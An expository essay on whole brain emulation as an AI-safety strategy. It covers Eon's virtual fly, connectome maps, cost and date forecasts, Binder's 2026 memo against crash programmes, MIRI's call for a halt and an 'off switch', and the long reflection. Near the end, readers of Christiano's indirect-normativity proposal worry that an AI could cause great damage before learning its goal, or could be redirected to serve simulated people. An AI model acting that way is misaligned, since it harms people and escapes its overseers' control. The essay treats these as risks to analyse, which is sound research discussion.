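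### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the earlier brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from the proboscis experiment, in which always predicting "no movement" would have been 87 per cent accurate.

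Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful than the announcement. The company combined Shiu's model with an existing virtual body with 87 joints. When the body touches simulated sugar or dust, the program activates the corresponding sensory neurons and lets the signals spread through the brain for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into simple instructions, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

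The brain model only selects among these actions. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The model does not learn and has almost no internal states such as hunger.

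*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few simple rules could replace the brain and produce much the same video, because the controllers can already walk and groom. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a University of Washington experiment that supports this. Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The two systems differ in that Brunton's team trained this translation, whereas Eon chose its own by hand. Even so, a virtual fly's ability to walk is poor evidence that the brain inside it is a fly's. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

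A better test would be to replace the fly's wiring in the model with random connections and see whether the behaviour changes. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, adds that researchers should compare activity inside the model with activity in real flies, because a model can reproduce a fly's behaviour without reproducing what causes it.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how accurate an emulation of a larger brain would need to be. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after developers remove connections or add noise, and expected big brains to be similarly tolerant, since each neuron matters less. Another replied that a tiny dose of LSD can transform a person's experience. The accuracy needed depends on whether the errors are independent. If a model makes some synapses slightly too strong and others slightly too weak, the errors may cancel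 out. If it leaves out a chemical signal that affects the whole brain, the errors are all in the same direction, and having more neurons doesn't help.

### The rest of the fly

Eon's fly has no nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands from the brain into coordinated movements. Researchers now have the wiring map they would need to add one. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord proofread and taken from one animal. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented this joint work by Janelia, Google and others in September 2026, although the 2025 preprint had already counted the map as finished.

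A separate map of the fly's brain and nerve cord suggests that the cord helps control the body, rather than only carrying out the brain's commands. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that the neurons controlling a part of the body respond mainly to sensors in that same part, and that long-range connections link these local loops. A model of the brain alone therefore misses much of how a fly controls its body.

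The new maps remove one obstacle to emulating a fly, but they do not include the rules by which the neurons work. A map made from a dead animal also cannot show how hunger or learning would have changed the animal's behaviour.

### Models that copy no wiring

A 2026 plan from Stanford would avoid the scanning problem by training a model on brain recordings instead of copying the brain's wiring. Simeon and colleagues tried something similar with worms in 2024, training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 animals. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the errors kept shrinking at the same rate as data was added, extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

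Such a model is a simulation, since it learns to match a brain's activity without reproducing what causes it. It could be very useful in medicine, for example to predict a treatment's effects. But a recording contains only what the brain did at the time. Schons and his co-authors compare this to training a language model on a person's diary. Asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or know that it didn't. For the same reason, people could not rely on a model trained on recordings to act as a particular trusted person would in a new situation.

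### Dates and costs

An earlier estimate by Sandberg had a median of about 2064. In 2026 Schons gave separate estimates for animals and humans.

| First convincing emulation | Date | Cost | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | none given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | up to ten more years and easily ten times the cost |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years and easily ten times the cost |

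Schons calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic, and both depend on researchers first succeeding with a smaller brain. With the delays he allows for, a human emulation might not arrive until sometime between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's date of 2064 is therefore compatible with Schons's forecast, and the late 2040s is closer to an early date than a central one.

A cost of tens of billions of dollars for a complete emulation also assumes much cheaper scanning. Schons estimates that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices. The cost of mapping has already fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

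Schons also expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first human emulation would be a generic brain without anybody's memories or personality. Salamon's plan and Shulman's both require emulations of particular people whose character others already know, and Schons gives no date for those. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the ability to learn out of their minimum requirements for an emulation, so a model could qualify without being able to remember a conversation.

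Better AI could bring these dates forward, and it has already made tracing neurons much faster. Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. More money would also help. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. That schedule would leave little of the 2030s for turning the map into a working emulation of a mouse.

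### If AGI comes first

The April 2026 memo considers how quickly emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that superintelligent AI would solve all the problems of software and experimental design, so the remaining question is how long the physical work would take.

Researchers would first have to find the rules by which neurons change. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for this step. The project would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare the emulation with real mice, which would take 2 to 4 months. Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months. These steps have to happen largely in order, because the mouse test needs the rules and nobody should scan a human before the mouse test succeeds.

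Adding up the ranges gives 7 to 20 months. The memo's own estimate is roughly six months at the very optimistic end and, more realistically, over twelve. The optimistic figure assumes that computer simulations replace most of the experiments, that everything works the first time, and that the project spends around $10 billion on equipment. Finishing a human scan in three months, for example, would require about 64,000 of the faster microscopes.

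A careful project would probably take longer. The scan destroys the brain, so if the team later found that it had failed to record an important molecule, it would have to start again with another volunteer. It might want to test the method on monkeys first. Slow changes in personality would be especially hard to rule out, because the team would have to run an emulation through a year of its own life to find out whether it was still sane at the end. Even at five times human speed, the memo's upper limit for early emulations, that one test would add more than two months.

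AI might also find a faster method. The memo describes this as unlikely, because any scanner would have to extract petabytes of information from details about 15 nanometres wide, but it does not examine the alternatives closely. The limits on growing neurons and treating tissue are better established. Even if a new kind of scanner took only a day, the rules and the mouse test would still take about five months on the memo's lowest figures. During those months, AI powerful enough to direct the project would already exist, without emulated people to help control it.

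## A crash programme for human emulation, and the 2026 case against it

Emulated people could help to control AGI only if somebody greatly sped up emulation research. In the comments where he quoted MIRI's 2017 estimate, Bensinger proposed at least attempting a "Manhattan Project" for emulation. He imagined running a thousand copies of the best researchers at a thousand times human speed.

Bensinger expected this to solve two problems. He didn't think humanity could stop AI progress indefinitely with its present technology, but he thought it could easily do so with a thousand fast researchers, though he didn't explain how. They could also develop nanotechnology, which he thought required a lot of time but not superhuman intelligence. He called the proposal "a desperation move" and wasn't confident about the rest of it, since emulation research had been slow and running so many fast copies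 would take much better computers.

### Nine days of thought

The 2017 estimate was that fifty copies of von Neumann would have even odds of developing decisive nanotechnology in 25 years. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would shorten only part of that work. They could do 25 years of thinking in about nine days, but the project would also need laboratory experiments, which don't run any faster for an emulation.

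If a project needs H years of thought and E years of experiments, one after the other, and its emulations run s times as fast as a living person, it will take

E + H/s

calendar years. Suppose experiments take up five of the 25 years. At a thousand times human speed, the project takes five years and one week. At five times human speed it takes nine years, so emulations that are 200 times slower don't even double its length. If the experiments take only six months, speed matters much more, because the project then takes about six months with the fast emulations and more than five years with the slow ones. Very fast emulations are therefore worth the trouble only if nanotechnology is almost entirely a matter of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it mostly is, but the Ottawa group had to make and test each new molecular tool.

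Politics would also slow the project. To stop AI development, the copies would have to persuade governments or supervise computing sites, and ministers and engineers would still think at normal human speed.

### Could anyone hurry emulation?

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute invited about thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could arrive before AGI. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists three conditions for developing emulation first to be a workable strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

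Some speakers were very optimistic about the second condition. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a project could scan every synapse in under a year for less than $100 million, and that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, could learn to interpret the result. Later estimates of the cost of a scan ranged from $4 billion to $100 billion. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan for a world with ten years left before AGI. It combined expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels for the receptors at each synapse. Experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clusters of laboratory-grown tissue, would then help show how those synapses behave.

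Other speakers had doubts. Niccolò Zanichelli questioned whether either static maps or recordings from living brains would be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, which would not leave enough time to finish Dalrymple's plan. Jacob Cannell said that scanning and running an emulation must cost no more than AGI.

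The participants disagreed on when AGI would arrive, though many considered an early date plausible. They thought emulations might help align AI, but also that learning how human thought works might speed up AI development. They expected emulation to need a large organisation with shared goals, more like an engineering project than ordinary science. Most neuroscientists were sceptical of emulation, and the participants thought the billion-dollar Human Brain Project had made it less credible. They broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed updating, and the plan was to publish a new version at the next year's workshop.

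The participants also voted on projects to fund. The winners were a survey of scanning methods ($3,000), a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that it kept its memories ($2,000), and a study of how brain–computer interfaces could make AI safer ($1,000). One group proposed a $10 million attempt to copy a mouse. They would film the mouse throughout its life, train an artificial network to behave like it, and then scan its brain to check the result.

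The next workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2024, with about sixty participants. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes four approaches that they compared:

- detailed emulation
- cheaper "lo-fi" models based on partial data
- brain–computer interfaces
- building human social traits into AI

They did not settle on a best path, and Rao lists uncertainty about cost and time among the main obstacles. The new roadmap was still being planned, and its working group expected it to take a few more months. Some participants hoped that better AI would help. Patrick Mineault estimated that a million hours of brain recordings would be equivalent to about a trillion words or word fragments of text, so there might already be nearly enough recordings to train a large model, though it would only be a simulation.

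Foresight Institute has since announced an endowment to fund yearly grants and a grand prize for achieving emulation. By its 2025 workshop, the institute's aim had broadened to include tools to help people work with AI systems or compete against them (Foresight Institute, 2025). The workshops produced a useful list of experiments and brought the field together, but they gave little reason to think that a human emulation could be ready before AGI. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, and McIntyre's five years run out in 2028.

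### What it would cost to run one

The April 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition argues that emulations would be too slow and expensive for Bensinger's purpose even if they arrived in time. Its author is almost certainly Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* lists the memo under the username djbinder, whose forum profile describes a physics doctorate followed by research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Open Philanthropy. AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* describes the same career.

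Binder estimates that one emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are standard AI chips made by Nvidia. At his central figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

Memory determines the number of chips. A simple program would update each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per simulated second. Nearly all of these updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which cuts the arithmetic to what about 5,000 chips can handle. But a signal could reach any synapse at any moment, so the computer has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory:

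number of chips = number of synapses × bytes per synapse ÷ memory per chip.

An emulation that can learn needs about 20 bytes per synapse, or about 3.4 million gigabytes in total, even if the program stores some numbers with reduced precision. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 chips, which cost about $80,000 an hour. Binder reaches the lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after that.

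The speed limit comes from synchronisation. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before the next one begins. At N times human speed, each step can last no longer than

100/N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed a step can last only ten microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. Using more chips would shorten the calculation, at a higher price. But at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about the time a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back. At a thousand times it lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light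 travels only 30 metres.

This limit is probably less strict than Binder suggests. In a real brain, signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so chips that simulate distant regions might not have to exchange signals after every step. But nobody has come close to even five times human speed. The Fudan simulation, which used much simpler neurons, ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

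Binder compares the emulation with a senior professional who earns $200 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thought costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, or 200 and 40 times the professional's rate. Those are the costs if the emulation works every hour it runs. A faithful copy of a person would need sleep and time off, and if it worked 2,000 hours a year, each hour of work would cost over four times as much. Owners could avoid this extra cost by restarting a rested copy for every shift, as in Shulman's scheme. The emulation compares even less favourably with AI, since the same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

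### The earlier plans at five times human speed

At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give each emulation only about 20 years of thought, at a cost of about $1.4 billion. A problem that requires 25 years of thought would take them five years, so a rival would catch up before they solved it. A thousand emulations would do as much thinking as 5,000 living people, but an organisation of that size could hire 5,000 people today without scanning anyone.

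Binder relies on a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. All the world's AI chips could now run about 2,000 emulations, or between 1,000 and 4,000 over his full range of estimates for the computing power each needs. One per cent of the chips could run about 20. The table applies his central figure to Bensinger's researchers and to the 20,000 inspectors in the earlier example of an AGI ban. The row for a thousand times human speed is based on the generous assumption that speed keeps rising in proportion to the number of chips.

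| Plan | Copies running at once | H100s needed | Compared with all AI chips at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's researchers at five times human speed | 1,000 | 20 million | half |
| The same researchers at a thousand times human speed | 1,000 | 4 billion | 100 times as many |
| Inspectors for an AGI ban | 20,000 | 400 million | 10 times as many |

The emulated inspectors would cost about $800 million an hour, or $7 trillion a year. Human inspectors would cost a tiny fraction of that, so governments would have to value the emulations' ability to forget very highly to choose them.

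These are today's prices, though, and nobody expects a human emulation before the 2040s without AGI. Chips will be cheaper by then, but nobody knows by how much. If AGI comes first, prices could fall much faster. Binder himself argued in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. Emulations would then be affordable, but AI would be cheaper too, and the most dangerous years would probably be over. Running costs are therefore a strong objection to relying on emulations soon after AGI arrives, but a weaker one if emulations have decades to mature.

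### Could emulations become much cheaper?

One way to cut the cost is *distillation*, training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to do everything a brain does. A single H100 chip can do roughly that many in the arithmetic that ordinary neural networks use. If somebody could distil an emulation that far, it might need a handful of chips instead of 20,000, and many of Binder's objections about cost would no longer apply.

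Carlsmith's figure, however, is for matching the brain's abilities, which doesn't require preserving a particular person. Binder thinks a distilled copy could probably imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little compute. He is much less confident that it could capture how that person's beliefs and memories would change over years, because it might have to learn this from examples. The original emulation, running at five times human speed, would need two calendar years to produce ten subjective years of examples, at a cost of about $700 million. It would also have to live through those ten years, possibly many times, just to provide training data.

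A distilled copy would have the same weakness as a model trained on brain recordings, although developers would have much better data because they could record every emulated neuron. Each round of compression would also give people less reason to trust the copy.

Special hardware looks more promising. An H100 is poorly suited to emulation because its fastest circuits perform a kind of arithmetic that brain models can't use, and because an emulation fills the chip's memory long before it uses up its computing power. A chip with four times as much memory could reduce the number needed from 20,000 to about 5,000. But each chip would then have to simulate four times as many neurons, so unless it also calculated faster, the emulation could run at no more than about twice human speed. Engineers would have to improve memory, calculation and communication together. At the 2023 workshop, Michael Andregg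 of the computing company Fathom Radiant warned that people often leave communication out of their estimates.

A chip that gave each neuron its own circuit would avoid the speed limit on calculation, because it wouldn't have to work through millions of neurons one after another. Bensinger was relying on some advance of this size when he wrote that much better hardware was crucial. His plan requires a new kind of computer as well as a new kind of brain science, and the hardware might also be useful for brain-like AI.

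### Why the plan would need a halt first

Binder argues that emulations will arrive too late and be too weak to make a difference as long as AI development continues freely. If they arrive a year or more after AGI, they will compete with AI systems that are cheaper, cleverer and easier to improve. He also doubts that they would be more trustworthy than AI systems. Developers can study an AI model's internal workings and spend years testing it, whereas an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like a drunk or insane person. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has faced.

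Some advocates hope that emulations would go beyond the human level. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that an emulation could make itself more intelligent and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone. Binder replies that if small chemical changes can alter somebody's personality, a large increase in intelligence might alter it far more. Everyone else would also have to stop improving ordinary AI while the emulation caught up.

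He therefore thinks the best case for funding emulation is a world that recognises the danger and agrees to a global halt, which gives emulations time to mature. He then estimates what an early investment would achieve in that world. Suppose that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulations would take T months to build, and that early funding makes them ready Δ months sooner. The funding makes a difference only if the halt lasts until the emulations are ready but would have collapsed during the Δ months saved. The chance of that is about

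hΔe^(−hT).

This chance is small if the halt is very stable, because the emulations will be ready in time anyway. It is also small if the halt is very unstable, because the halt will collapse long before they are ready. The chance is greatest when the halt's expected length equals the time needed to build the emulations (h = 1/T), where it reaches Δ/(eT), with e about 2.72.

Binder supposes that building emulations takes 12 months and that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months. Even in the best case, the chance that this makes the difference is 0.9 per cent, and he uses 0.3 per cent as a more typical figure. He gives a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people would be useful for safety in a way that nothing cheaper could match, and a 10 per cent chance that world politics would then permit a halt. Finally, he assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk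 of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The total benefit is

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. Spending $10 million would achieve about half as much for a tenth of the price, which Binder thinks might be worthwhile. Spending $1 billion would achieve less than twice as much for ten times the price, which he thinks is not.

Apart from the build time, these inputs are mostly guesses, as Binder recognises. Raising both of his 10 per cent probabilities to 50 per cent would make the result 25 times as large. He also leaves out what emulations might contribute after the transition to AGI and whether they would have moral rights.

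The 12-month build time matters most, because it depends on very capable AI already existing and doing nearly all the scientific work. The halt must therefore begin after AI has reached that level and still allow people to use it. If governments stopped AI development before then, scientists would have to build emulations themselves over several decades. A halt with an expected length of ten years has a 90 per cent chance of lasting one year, but less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting forty, so an early halt would have to be far more stable than a late one.

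On the other hand, early research would achieve more under an early halt, because no superhuman AI would make it obsolete. As an invented example, suppose $1 billion would let scientists finish in 35 years instead of 40. With a halt of the most favourable length, the chance that this money made the difference would be about 5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for $1 billion in Binder's own scenario. His comparison with AI also matters less under an early halt, because the strongest competitors would not exist. His low estimate therefore applies mainly to a late halt, and people who expect an early one have a better case for investing in emulation now.

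### Would AI-scale funding be enough?

Binder accepts that emulation might arrive much sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go to AI, but he considers this unlikely before AGI. Projects devoted to emulation probably receive tens of millions of dollars a year, so even $1 billion would be a huge increase.

The field is too small to spend extra money quickly, because new laboratories need years to hire and train staff. Binder expects the money to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Some of the work might also be wasted. A complete map of a mouse brain would be of little use if it left out a molecule that later turned out to be important, and until researchers know the rules by which neurons work, they can't be sure what to record. Very few people study those rules, and Binder thinks this research may not get far without AI that is close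 to AGI.

The Manhattan Project is a misleading comparison in this respect, because physicists had discovered fission and had good reason to expect that a bomb would work before it began. Emulation researchers still lack some of the basic rules, and money can't make neurons mature faster. A crash programme would also increase the danger of helping AI developers. If $100 million of emulation research brings AGI forward by about a day, then at the same rate $10 billion would bring it forward by around three months.

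### MIRI's turn towards a halt

MIRI now favours a halt for reasons that have little to do with emulation. In 2017 its leaders expected an aligned AGI with limited tasks to end the acute risk period. By the end of 2020 Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy aim is an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors.

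This happened because MIRI's leaders had lost more of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI's leaders had expected. If governments are not ready for a halt, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Most of its researchers gave AGI forecasts in a late 2023 poll, and the median was nine years.

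Soares proposed that researchers give up trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on emulation or on making people more intelligent. One reason is that a government could find it very hard to tell when it was safe enough to resume work on AGI. Soares thinks emulation is far less risky and has a much clearer criterion for success. He and Yudkowsky believe people should leave alignment to cleverer successors, who might be emulations, rather than attempt it at their present level of ability.

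Soares is probably right that people could judge an emulation more easily than an AGI, because they could compare it with the person who was scanned. Slow changes in personality would still be hard to rule out, though.

The forum post *Two paths to win the AGI transition* describes a similar plan, which is to delay AGI, develop digital humans, and then improve them carefully while policing AI worldwide. The digital humans would need a long head start so that competition didn't force them to give up their human values. The post disagrees with Binder about cost, and expects that an efficient digital human could run faster than a living person on a single server. Its only answer to the objection that AGI will arrive first is the delay.

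Bensinger hoped fast emulations would make it possible to stop AI development, but Soares and Binder both see emulations as something to build after it has stopped. If governments can't keep a halt in place for decades without emulations, the emulations probably won't be ready in time. If they can, they don't need emulations to end the immediate danger, though they might still want them for solving alignment.

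As of December 2026, there is no international agreement to halt AGI development. An agreement that left room for emulation would also be harder to enforce. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on large new training runs, and inspectors can search for such runs by looking for large clusters of chips. Binder estimates that each emulation would need a cluster of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, and the cluster's owners could use the same chips to train an AI.

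## A long reflection carried out by emulated people

If a halt lasted long enough for scientists to build emulations, the emulated people could study AI and also help decide what humanity should do once it is safe. Making that decision is the purpose of the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose.

### What the reflection is for

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) brings together two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill explained the idea. He pointed out that Aristotle was very clever and cared deeply about ethics, but defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill argued that people today are probably making moral mistakes just as bad without noticing, and that if humanity settled other stars before finding those mistakes, it might spread them too far to undo.

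MacAskill therefore wants people to reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then spend a very long time on ethics before doing anything irreversible. In one interview he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in the other he suggested perhaps a million years. The online encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* cites a shorter period from Ord, "centuries (or more)". MacAskill thinks humanity has time for this, because the Earth has between half a billion and a billion years left. If a billion years were an eighty-year life, 10,000 years would be about seven hours and a million years about a month.

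During the reflection, people could still do what nearly every moral view approves of, such as ending poverty, learning more about the world and becoming more intelligent or better at empathy. MacAskill also wanted AI systems to suggest arguments, with humans judging them, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it. At the end of the reflection, people might agree on a common purpose, or compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different ideals.

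In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord places the reflection second in a strategy with three phases. As *What is existential security?* explains, humanity would first reach a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. The risk has to be extremely low because it accumulates. With a constant risk r per calendar year, the chance of getting through a reflection that needs H years of thought, by people who think s times as fast as we do, is

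e^(−rH/s).

At ordinary human speed, a risk of only 0.01 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

MacAskill has since become less confident that reflection would lead people to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse compare people today with walkers who set off from the same place and have each gone ten metres. They are still close together but may not be after a hundred miles. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal, and it may disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. People who upload themselves could also modify their own minds in many different ways and move further apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade and compromise.

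In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could reach a very good future. He contrasts this with utopianism, which means picking an ideal society and aiming straight for it. He now treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia.

### Finishing in a few calendar years

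In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Ord and MacAskill's figures seemed far too high, at least in calendar time. He thought fast emulations could complete the reflection in a few calendar years without cutting corners or taking serious risks.

| Subjective length of the reflection | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Calendar time at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | under four months | 60 years |
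| 10,000 years | 10 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 million years | 1,000 years | 200,000 years |

Bensinger is right if the reflection takes a few centuries or even a few thousand years and the emulations run a thousand times as fast as people. At five times human speed, which Binder considers the limit for early emulations, three calendar years would give each emulation 15 years of thought, much less than an academic career.

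A faster reflection would also be less exposed to disasters in the outside world. With the same risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection rises from 37 per cent to 82 per cent at five times human speed, and to 99.9 per cent at a thousand times. But speed would not reduce dangers among the emulations themselves, such as a coup, because they would still experience all 10,000 years.

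Running emulations faster also doesn't reduce the number of people needed. MacAskill's ten billion people would do 100 trillion person-years of thinking in 10,000 years. To match that in ten calendar years, a project would need ten billion emulations running at a thousand times human speed. A hundred emulations at that speed would do a hundred-millionth as much thinking. Perhaps a hundred good thinkers would be enough, since most of the ten billion would repeat each other's arguments, but then the case for the plan depends on who those hundred are.

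Running emulations faster would not speed up all of the work. Bensinger expected people to need the equivalent of centuries of progress on how brains encode morality and how moral reasoning works, as well as decades of experience with actual AGI systems, before they could safely build an AGI that fully shared human values. Emulations would still have to wait for experiments on living brains, and they could gain experience with AGI faster only if the AGI systems ran faster too.

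### What a hundred deliberators would cost

Suppose a project runs 100 emulated deliberators for ten calendar years, at Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour each. There are about 8,766 hours in a year, so the bill is

100 × $40,000 × 8,766 × 10 ≈ $350 billion.

The project would need about two million H100 chips, or 5 per cent of all the AI chips expected in the world at the end of 2026. At five times human speed, each deliberator would get 50 subjective years in a decade. That makes 5,000 person-years, at $70 million each. Five hundred living scholars could supply as many working years over the same decade for about $2 billion, if each earned $200 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. For the extra $348 billion, the project would get people who could each follow a question for 50 years instead of ten, though living scholars can come close to that by training students.

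A longer reflection costs proportionately more. At five times human speed, 300 subjective years would take 60 calendar years and cost $2.1 trillion. The deliberators would have to run at a thousand times human speed to fit 10,000 subjective years into a decade. If more chips could achieve that speed, which is doubtful, the project would need 400 million H100s and cost $70 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output.

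These are 2026 prices. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the ten-year project would cost $350 million, and a world that was already safe could wait for prices to fall that far. But if the world was safe because governments restricted AI chips, companies might have little reason to develop cheaper ones.

### An imaginary reflection as a definition of human values

An emulated person could also serve as a reference for human values without anyone running the emulation. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a method of finding out what it should value instead of a list of values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise definition. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, and his proposal works roughly as follows:

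1. Researchers record data from a volunteer's brain and define H as the mathematical model that best explains the data.
2. They define T as an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and suppose that H can use it for as long as necessary.
3. With T, the imagined volunteer could create companions, run copies or simulate whole civilisations, and would eventually enter a number that depends on how good the AI's actions are.
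4. The real AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this imaginary reflection, not carry it out, much as anyone can guess that a decent volunteer would not want the AI to torture people. The reflection can therefore last a million imagined years, and nobody needs to finish an emulation first. But the proposal requires an AGI that reliably pursues the goal its developers give it, so it cannot replace emulation in a plan that avoids AGI. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

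Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short statement of the idea, found several weaknesses. One reader imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. The definition would still specify exactly one person, but the AI could not work out what that person wanted. Even with the full data, an early AI might not have enough computing power to model a human being usefully. Christiano had suggested that it could use people's knowledge of one another, or just ask them. Others pointed out that an AI might do great damage before it learned enough about its goal to avoid it. The imagined people might also decide that they should look after themselves, and instruct the AI to serve them instead of the living.

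In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) suggests that emulation may be the only way to align something cleverer than ourselves. He notes that a faster copy of a person would be more capable than the original and would probably still care about her. He suspects that any other AI that serves her well across many tasks would have to contain a model of her so detailed that it amounted to an emulation.

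Wyeth would build the copy by training a network to predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain. The recordings would get more out of date as training went on, so the network would have to predict her decisions instead of reading them off. This would avoid having to scan every synapse. But like other models trained on recordings, the network might not behave as she would in new situations, which Wyeth considers the main unsolved problem. He also doesn't believe in "human values" as such, only in the values of particular people. If he is right, an emulation can be a good reference for one person's values, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the values of billions of people.

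### Whom to copy

A project could choose its hundred deliberators by lottery. That would be fair, but the sample would be small. It would have a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with a given view held by 1 per cent of humanity, and an 88 per cent chance of including nobody from a given country of ten million people.

It matters whom the project copies, because careful thought may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who start with different values can reflect for a very long time, make no factual or logical mistakes, and still disagree. Some people may also not want to act on what they learn. A surprising number of people who read Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts believed something like the opposite, that careful thought would lead everyone to the same conclusions, even a global dictator.

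Some of Wyeth's readers worried about power. One described a charming chief executive who seemed not to value other people, and argued that a perfect copy of such a person would be as dangerous as a rogue AI. Wyeth answered that he wanted to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against anyone dangerous. That might work if they all had similar computing power, but not if one could secretly run a million copies of himself.

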